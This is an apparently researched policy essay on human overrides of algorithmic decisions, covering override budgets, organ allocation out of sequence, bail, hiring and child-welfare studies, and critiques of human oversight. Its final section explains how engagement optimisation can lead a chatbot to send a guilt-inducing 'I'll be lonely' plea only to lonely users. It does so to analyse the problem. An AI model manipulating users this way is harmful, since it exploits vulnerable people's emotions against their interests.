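With random displacement, reviewers must be right about more than 75% of the people they add to improve on the tool's decisions, because 75% of the people they displace belong in the programme. This threshold rises as the tool becomes more accurate. An agency can make the reviewers' task easier by having the weakest approvals checked as carefully as the refusals. If all 40 displaced people came from the 50 who needed care less, the programme would serve 30 more people who belong in it. Few reviewers would enjoy this work, since it means withdrawing care from people who have already been promised it.

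The agency could instead hold back 40 places for reviewers to fill. Nobody would then lose care they already had, but the applicants the tool ranked 161st to 200th would miss out. A reviewer who has read one woman's file and spoken to her carer knows what an override would do for her, but probably knows nothing about the person in 200th place.

Displacement also complicates the rule that only a person may refuse someone. Overriding one refusal means refusing someone else, so a person would have to consider that case too.

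### Overrides as a limited stock

A caseworker may have only a few free housing units, or a manager may tolerate only a few exceptions a month. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) therefore treats overrides as a limited supply that shrinks with each use. In its model, two households compete for one place in each round. The default rule gives the place to the worse-off household. The caseworker can see how much each household would benefit, and may override the rule if the other would benefit more. The gain from the override is the difference between the two benefits.

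She should use an override only when

gain ≥ V(t−1, b) − V(t−1, b−1)

t is the number of cases left, including the current one, and b is the number of overrides left. V is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining cases if she uses her overrides as well as possible. After she decides the current case, t−1 cases remain. She has b−1 overrides left if she used one on the current case and b if she didn't, so the difference in V between these two situations is what the saved override would be worth later.

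Suppose she has one override, and the gain in each case is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she reaches the last case with the override unused, she will use it whatever the gain, which will be 0.5 on average. With two cases left, the threshold is therefore 0.5.

With three cases left, her threshold is the expected value of saving the override for the last two. Half the time, the first of those two offers more than 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and she uses the override. Otherwise she keeps it for the last case and expects 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The same reasoning gives 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.695, with four cases left, and about 0.85 with ten.

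The threshold is lower when more overrides remain. With three cases and two overrides left, it is 0.375, the difference between the value of two overrides over the last two cases (1) and the value of one (0.625). A caseworker with two overrides left would therefore use one for an applicant if it would produce a gain of 0.5, but a caseworker with only one left would not, even though the applicant's need is the same.

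About half the time, the default rule in the published model already chooses the household that would benefit more, so an override gains nothing. If half the cases in the uniform example also offered no gain, the threshold with two cases left would fall to 0.25.

The paper's main result is that the size of the gains does not affect how often an ideal caseworker overrides. If gains ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold with two cases left would be 50, and she would still override half the time. Pokharel and colleagues prove that stretching or shifting the distribution of households' benefits does not change how often she overrides, as long as the numbers of cases and overrides left stay the same.

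The shape of the distribution does matter. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, as when housing gets a family away from immediate danger, she should wait for one of the rare cases. If gains are fairly similar, waiting achieves little. In the most extreme examples with two cases and one override, the ideal caseworker used the override on the first case about a third of the time when gains barely varied, and less than 1% of the time when a few were far larger than the rest. An office that rarely overrides may therefore be saving its overrides for emergencies, which is another reason auditors can't judge an office by its override rate alone.

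The model assumes that the caseworker sees the gain exactly, and Pokharel and colleagues are unsure whether the result would hold if her estimates contained errors of a fixed size. The model also makes a moral assumption, because every override takes the place from the worse-off household and gives it to one that would benefit more. Somebody who thinks the worst-off should always come first would reject all of these overrides, so the threshold is useful only to an agency that has already decided to let benefit sometimes outweigh need.

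The reason overrides are scarce also matters. When there are only five housing units, the caseworker has to ration them. But the agency can change a monthly quota on overrides, and it would be hard to justify leaving a mistaken record uncorrected because the quota had run out.

### Homelessness services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They relied on their own judgement, so there was no official recommendation that they could override. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the usual pattern of placements, and counted every departure from that pattern as an override. Some of these departures may be ordinary decisions that the tree failed to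 predict.

Vacancies seem to have affected caseworkers' decisions. For every 4.4 additional departures from transitional housing in the previous week (one standard deviation), the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds that a caseworker would choose transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter were 10% higher, though the evidence for that is weaker. When more households had left the shelters, caseworkers more often chose a shelter against the tree's prediction.

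In the model, an override sacrifices less when a place is empty, so the threshold for overriding is lower. But caseworkers who simply gave out whatever was available might behave the same way, and Pokharel and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check. The result also suggests that two families with the same needs could get different placements because they arrived in different weeks.

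The odds that caseworkers departed from the pattern were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October. The model predicts early use when gains are fairly similar. However, households that have waited over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, and budgets reset in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, so these differences are poor evidence that caseworkers were deliberately rationing their overrides.

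### Organs offered out of order

In US organ allocation, the people making overrides had no such stock to conserve. More than 100,000 patients are waiting for an organ. When one becomes available, an algorithm finds the patients with a compatible blood type and other matching traits and ranks them in a list called a match run. For kidneys, the order depends mainly on waiting time, and also on factors such as distance, whether the patient is a child, and whether the patient's antibodies would attack most donor organs. An organ procurement organisation, one of about 55 non-profits with government contracts, is supposed to offer the organ to the first patient's doctor. If the doctor refuses, the organisation goes to the next patient.

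The algorithm finds only possible matches, so doctors often refuse organs, and hospitals differ greatly in what they accept. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) cites a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly patients received a kidney. The list therefore guaranteed that somebody would consider the organ on behalf of the person at the top, but never that the person would receive it.

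Procurement organisations increasingly ignored that guarantee. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) puts the share of allocations out of sequence at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024, or 4,595 kidneys, were allocated out of sequence. Organisations also started skipping much earlier in the list, typically around position 466 in 2020 and around position 29 by 2024.

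The New York Times' *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025) found that when procurement organisations bypassed the waiting list, they almost always used an "open offer", in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan whose antibodies made matches rare, was first on the regular list for a compatible kidney in excellent condition. A hospital in Illinois had received the kidney for a multi-organ transplant, which it then cancelled. By then the kidney had been outside the donor's body for only ten hours, and a kidney on a pump can last up to 48. LifeGift, the Texas procurement organisation, let the Illinois hospital keep it, and it went to a man 3,557 places below Marcus who had been waiting less than six months. Marcus later received a less compatible kidney and still needs dialysis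 two days a week.

### Whether skipping rescued organs

The organisations' main defence is that an organ can spoil while one doctor after another refuses it. If a kidney would otherwise have gone to waste, giving it to the 3,000th person on the list displaces nobody, because it adds one kidney to the supply. Neergaard reports that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. AOPO, the association of procurement organisations, calls these shortcuts "rescue pathways" and wants the government to make it easier for hospitals to accept organs.

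Government pressure did contribute. In 2020, regulators moved to grade procurement organisations and to remove the worst performers starting in 2026. Regulators and insurers also judge hospitals by how many patients survive the first year after a transplant, which discourages hospitals from accepting imperfect organs. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers have also blamed a rule change that made distance from the donor a basis for allocating kidneys. Leaders of procurement organisations told The New York Times that having to offer organs more widely took up time.

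Some shortcuts had little to do with saving an organ. Receiving hospitals pay a set fee, so an organisation that places organs faster spends less on staff. Mid-America Transplant, based in St. Louis, required open offers for kidneys that had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the threshold to eight hours and later to six.

Yu and colleagues tested the claim that the skipped kidneys were hard to place by looking at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. Patients at a median position of 9 accepted the kidneys placed in order, while the others went to patients at a median position of 462. The donor's age and health could not explain this difference, because both kidneys came from the same person.

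Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first kidney, even though that hospital was the obvious choice if the difficulty was finding a willing one. Out-of-sequence kidneys typically travelled farther than those placed in order and spent about 24 hours without a blood supply, compared with 19. Recipients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups.

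The comparison has gaps. One kidney may be damaged when its partner is not, and the data did not record this. A hospital that takes a risk on one kidney may be reluctant to take the same risk with a second patient. And because the study included only kidneys that surgeons transplanted, it can't establish how many would otherwise have gone unused. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the donor's health explains most of these cases.

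National figures are less conclusive. The share of organs thrown away rose as skipping became common, but organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would also raise that share. The records are unreliable too. Staff at several organisations told The New York Times that they logged an open offer only if it succeeded, which would make their results look good whether or not skipping helped. Others always gave "time constraints" as the reason for skipping, even when this was false.

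### Who lost

Among the paired kidneys, the out-of-sequence recipients were in several respects better off than people who received the partner kidney in order.

| Recipients | Out of sequence | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| White | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Asian | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Male | 66.1% | 56.9% |
| Privately insured | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 17.1% | 10.2% |
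| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

Open offers can favour wealthier and healthier patients without anyone intending it. A hospital with an open offer wants a patient who can arrive quickly and is likely to survive the year, and these patients probably meet both conditions more often. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call, according to The New York Times. One of them, UVA Health, said the patients on its list had agreed to accept lower-quality organs. That is a reasonable basis for a list, but 37% of the kidneys that organisations placed outside the normal process in 2024 had above-average quality scores.

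The New York Times also found that more than 1,200 people had died over five years after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped, though their doctors might have refused the organs anyway. Damon Gault was eighth in line for a heart in 2023. The Los Angeles organisation OneLegacy offered the heart to two patients and then made an open offer to a hospital, which chose one of its own patients, who was 115th in line. Gault died six weeks later. OneLegacy said it had less than 12 hours to find a recipient and that the hospital was already sending a surgeon for the lungs.

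Being skipped does not always harm a patient, because a doctor may turn down a mediocre kidney for someone who can safely wait for a better one. In an open offer, though, nobody judges whether patients at the other hospitals can safely wait, and those hospitals may not even know that the organ exists.

### The federal response

An oversight committee could have discouraged overrides by examining the reasons for each one. It took no action in more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed, and its most severe measure in five years was a notice of noncompliance. Its members were volunteers, mostly transplant doctors and procurement officials, and by 2024 they had too many cases to examine each one closely.

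In February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency responsible for the system, ordered the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, to produce a plan for fixing the problem. HRSA stated that an offer must go to an individual patient, not a hospital. Many organisations had justified skipping patients as a way to avoid waste, but HRSA replied that the exception for avoiding waste does not cover them. It only lets a hospital that already has an organ give it to another patient if the intended recipient can't use it and that particular organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA also wanted an audit of vague reasons for skipping patients, and a way for the public to see how often patients missed organs they had been matched with.

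A public dashboard followed in August and showed an out-of-sequence share of 15.2% for June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In April 2026 the OPTN board heard that skipping had fallen since 2025. The fall does not seem to have caused a surge in discarded organs. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reported that the share of kidneys thrown away fell in 2025. Transplants from deceased donors also fell, which the group blames on fewer donations.

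Banning every exception would still waste some organs. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, said in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) that hardly anyone disputes the need for a rescue pathway. In January 2026 the OPTN board discussed one for kidneys that meet set criteria for being hard to place. Several hospitals would consider the kidney simultaneously, within a time limit, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. This would save much of the time that open offers save, and patients would still be chosen by their rank on the list.

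Another option is to change the order itself. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes giving older local patients priority for older kidneys, so that many placements surgeons now want to make out of sequence would follow the sequence. A written priority would also displace people, but patients and doctors could see who would be displaced and argue about the rule before the next organ arrived.

By April the board's working group had drafted criteria for hard-to-place kidneys and a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record. Several other parts of the plan were unfinished or on hold, some because they needed major changes to the computer system. The pressure to place organs remains. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has let the government go ahead with a new rule for removing poorly performing procurement organisations.

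## Do people correct the machine's errors?

When a budget is fixed, an override helps only if the reviewer chooses better than the software did. Researchers have tested this in online experiments, bail courts, hiring offices and a child-welfare hotline. People who see a score usually decide better than they would alone, but worse than if they had followed it. The exceptions suggest when an agency should expect human review to help.

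### Experiments with automated advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A person may miss a problem because the software gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the problem in health care, describe a randomised trial from 2023 in which AI made clinicians more accurate and efficient overall. But nearly half of the errors clinicians made with its help were associated with automation bias. Clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable, and those interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. People who don't notice the effect are unlikely to correct for it by trying harder. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

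People also make the opposite mistake and overrule good advice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Each participant read 25 profiles and gave a probability for each in steps of 10%. Just over half also saw predictions from software the researchers had trained on similar cases. The researchers knew the actual outcomes because courts had released all these defendants.

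They scored each prediction as

1 − (p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.51 if he does. The researchers also counted false positives, meaning predictions of high risk for defendants who then caused no trouble.

| Who predicted | Average score | False positive rate |
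|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the software's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Software alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the software's prediction helped participants, but they lost part of the benefit when they departed from it for the wrong reasons. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw it outperformed the software, and more confident participants tended to do worse. Participants raised the software's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this difference seems to come from participants double counting previous convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the software had already taken into account.

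The participants were not judges, and race and gender were the only facts they had that the software lacked. The experiment therefore measures how people use a score when they have nothing useful to add, which is a hard test of human review. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen later added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Almost every presentation made people more accurate, but none led them to rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

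### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, it expressed differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

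That average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One of the experiments used the same design to test people on detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time at both. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. With birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either did alone.

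In both tasks, the person or the AI often had the right answer. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). People identifying birds came close to that maximum, while those judging reviews often trusted the wrong answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

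This is awkward for agencies that rely on human review. They often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, but human involvement reduced accuracy most, on average, on tasks where the software was better than people.

Policy should not be based on the average alone, though. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks, and their results varied greatly. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Average accuracy also doesn't account for the greater harm that wrongly refusing care can do.

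Most of the AI in those experiments is now outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the figures, and the results update as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Among the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

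Generative AI has evidently not removed the problem, but it may not have made it worse either, since the margins of error around 0.23 and 0.35 overlap. In the new analysis, people improved more when the AI explained its answer, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Both findings are correlations, and neither factor had a significant effect in the 2024 analysis. Many of the experiments measured speed or creative quality, which have little to do with overruling a refusal of care. The researchers checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

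### Bail judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

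Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm.

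But some of the algorithm's 80 are people the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to the point where everybody goes free. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would then have missed court or been rearrested. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

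Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. These shares account for chance, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges beat the algorithm.

Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which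 someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The two groups had similar levels of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The results are strong evidence against quick overrides based on written reports, but weaker evidence about overrides by a specialist who spends 40 minutes on a case and calls the applicant. Bail law in that city also gave judges a single measurable aim, which makes them easier to evaluate than officials who must weigh one person's need for care against another's.

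Employers have had a similar experience with hiring tests. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that testing made new workers stay about 15% longer on average. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

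After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour rating on the test. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test results. Where firms recorded output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, so there was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

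This evidence is less secure than that from the bail study. The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look like one who had ignored the test. No one assigned discretion at random, either. The researchers tried to allow for both problems but could not rule them out completely.

### The hotline workers who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to rate each case from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home.

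The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of information about a family, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. This created an experiment that no researcher could ethically have set up. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 cases.

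Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often. Their suspicions were usually justified. Social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

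Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, but workers were probably also reluctant to dismiss false alarms because they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had learned to screen cases before the tool existed. The tool also gave only a number, without a summary that might have tempted them to skip the records. Because the study examined past decisions, it could not establish which of these reasons mattered most.

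The fault usually changed the score only slightly, and the corrected score was still a prediction. But the study does show that staff who use a tool every day can notice faulty data. It is uncertain whether their successors will be able to, because new workers may never learn to screen a case without the score.

### Why the results differ

| People reviewing | What they knew that the software did not | Typical error in the software | Result |
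|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | Only race and gender | A forecast that proved wrong | Less accurate than the software |
| Bail judges | Details of the charges, signs of illness, housing | A forecast that proved wrong | 90% did worse, 10% better |
| Hiring managers | Interviews and CVs | A forecast that proved wrong | More exceptions went with shorter stays |
| Hotline workers | The call and the correct records | Missing facts about the family | Caught many underestimated risks |

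Reviewers need relevant information that the software lacks, but having it is not enough. All the bail judges received reports containing facts that the algorithm ignored, and most would have done better to ignore those facts too. The hotline workers, by contrast, could see the family's history, which bore directly on the score. A reviewer who telephones a home care applicant and learns that she can't dress herself on 12 days a month has similarly relevant information.

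Whether people can correct an error also depends on what kind it is. If a defendant with a 15% risk of missing court fails to appear, the score may have been reasonable, and nothing in his file would have shown in advance that he would be absent. If a family has a long record but the system shows zeros, anyone who opens the file can see that something is wrong. Decisions about benefits depend largely on present facts, such as what someone earned or whether they can wash without help. Reviewers should therefore find more correctable mistakes in benefits decisions than in bail decisions, provided they can check the facts.

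Errors are also easier to find when they cluster in a recognisable group. Suppose that 100 of the 800 people refused by the imaginary programme have conditions that come and go, and that this group includes 45 of the 50 people refused wrongly. Suppose too that reviewers reverse 60% of wrongful refusals and 5% of correct ones.

| Refusals reviewed | Wrongful refusals corrected | Correct refusals wrongly reversed |
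|---|---|---|
| The 100 with fluctuating conditions | 27 | About 3 |
| The other 700 | 3 | About 35 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the same reviewers help a great deal in the first group and do more harm than good in the second. An experiment that spreads the software's mistakes evenly across cases could make these reviewers look useless.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers because it leaves out some of their mistakes. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can never learn that someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, a benefits official doesn't hear from people who lose their care and do not appeal. Hiring managers could at least find out who had left, but their main duty was to fill vacancies.

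Reviewers also think about who will be blamed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright argues that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation, because they have a defence if the defendant reoffends, and the results are consistent with this. A reviewer who follows software to avoid blame will follow it even when it is wrong.

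Closer public scrutiny can change judges' decisions without improving them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed very little.

### Insurers' denials and what appeals reveal

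In health insurance, human review of software may exist only on paper. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over care after hospital stays concerns a program called nH Predict. Janhonen and colleagues link the lawsuit to a problem that a reviewer should be able to catch. Software may conclude that a patient who can't walk on level ground can go home and have physiotherapy there, without accounting for stairs at the entrance and on the way to the bedroom that a clinician could discover by asking one question.

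The patients allege that nine in ten appealed denials are reversed, but that rate is compatible with almost any error rate among the denials nobody contested. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win. The insurer may have been wrong only nine times, if the patients with good cases were the ones who appealed, or as many as 999 times, if the other patients were too ill to appeal or did not know they could.

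A reversal does not always prove that the original decision was unreasonable. The patient may have sent in new evidence, or the insurer may have paid because arguing would have cost more. Low reversal rates are also hard to interpret, especially when an agency rules on its own decisions, as Nebraska's health department did.

If a doctor approved all ten contested denials before they were issued, and nine were later reversed on the same evidence, the doctor's review did not protect those patients. To estimate how often the other denials were wrong, reviewers would need to check a random sample blind, as could be done to test Australia's aged-care tool.

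Reporting and litigation about another insurer, Cigna, concern denials issued in bulk, so review time is an obvious thing to examine. A doctor who spends ten seconds on a denial cannot have read the patient's records. Times that short would show that the medical review was nominal, but some of the denials could still be correct. For instance, rejecting a clinic's second bill for the same scan takes no medical judgement. A long review time also does not prove that the doctor considered the right facts.

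### Green's critique and the reply to it

Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise bad systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person who has the final say.

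Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, but it upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and if it does change sentences, the court still has to deal with its errors.

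Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the human overseers. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but Green places more of the responsibility on the people who chose to use such a system.

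Green wants agencies to justify software before they adopt it, rather than remove the human and leave the software in charge. They would need evidence that the software is sound and that any proposed human oversight works, as well as public approval. Software that has proved trustworthy could then make most decisions that need little discretion. People would decide alone where discretion is essential and the software is unreliable.

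The main reply is that poor conditions cause the failures. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily and can introduce new bias, but argue that its success depends on the staff, the technology and the organisation around them. They also distinguish three aims of oversight: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system would alone. The discouraging averages mostly concern the third aim, which is the most demanding. A reviewer could leave average accuracy unchanged, or reduce it slightly, and still prevent a few disastrous refusals.

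The hotline study supports this reply, and Green acknowledges that its workers overrode many of the tool's errors. But Gaube and colleagues have not yet shown that organisations that adopt their proposed framework catch more mistakes. Green accepts that better design may help, for example by having reviewers record their own view first, but he doubts that it will be enough, because judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

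Green's remaining objection is that effective review would make an unjust system easier to defend. The objection is persuasive for facial recognition, which some critics would oppose even if it never made a mistake. It is weaker for home care, because someone has to ration a limited budget with or without software, and better review can spare some people a wrongful refusal. The dispute over home care depends on how many wrongful refusals reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn, both of which an agency could measure. An agency that has never done so has no good reason to cite its reviewers in response to doubts about its software.

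## How systems come to manipulate people without anyone deciding it

An official who reviews a refusal of home care knows which decision to check. Manipulation is harder to review because people disagree about what counts as manipulation, and there may be no employee who chose it. A company can set software to maximise clicks or time spent, and the software can find a manipulative tactic by trial and error.

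### Persuasion, trickery and pressure

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three groups.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits a feed whose ranking nobody outside the company can see, but it fits less well with nagging and guilt trips, which people notice.

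Others regard manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason, as Iago does when he makes Othello suspicious. Still others regard it as pressure too weak to count as coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. This view accounts for nagging but not for misdirection, which involves no pressure. Defining manipulation as influence that either bypasses deliberation or exploits a weakness covers more of these cases, but doesn't explain what they have in common.

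A surgeon's choice of words is a borderline case of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. If a surgeon mentions only the survival rate because she thinks the operation is best, she applies no pressure and says nothing false. But the patient probably doesn't notice the effect of the wording, so on the hidden-influence account she may be manipulating him.

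Her defenders can say that she has to phrase the figure somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse pushing the rival out. The same answer applies to a company that defends the order of its feed by saying that something has to come first.

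Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with a purpose. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential version of the trickery account, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. That definition doesn't fit a ranking formula, which has no beliefs about norms. Michael Klenk's account fits software better, because he treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator influences people without regard for whether the method reveals reasons to them. Engineers who maximise viewing time without checking how the software achieves it could then be manipulating people, even if none of them wanted to. The account may cover too much, since a shop that plays whatever music sells most also disregards whether the music gives customers reasons to buy.

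### How optimisation finds a weakness

The process starts with a response that a company can record immediately, such as a click, a purchase, another minute of viewing or a thumbs-up. The software shows different items or wordings to different people and estimates which option works best for which kind of user. It then mostly shows the best option, while still trying others occasionally to improve its estimates. The choice for each user can be written as:

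a*(u) = arg max over a of E[r | a, u]

Here u is what the system has recorded about the user, a is a possible message or item, and r is the response, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. E is the predicted average response, and the formula picks the a with the highest average. It doesn't include why people respond, so someone who stays because a video is useful counts the same as someone who stays because she feels guilty.

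Suppose a chatbot app has 100,000 users and two possible messages for people about to leave. A friendly suggestion of another topic keeps 10% of any group talking. A plea that the chatbot will be lonely always works on 2% of users, all of them lonely, and never on anyone else.

| Who gets the plea | Stay because of the plea | Stay because of the suggestion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
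| Everybody | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 2,000 | 9,800 | 11,800 |
| Everyone who writes after midnight | 1,600 | 8,860 | 10,460 |

If the app had to send everyone the same message, the plea would lose by five to one and the company would drop it. Once the system can identify the susceptible users, it can send the plea only to them, which keeps 18% more people talking than never sending it.

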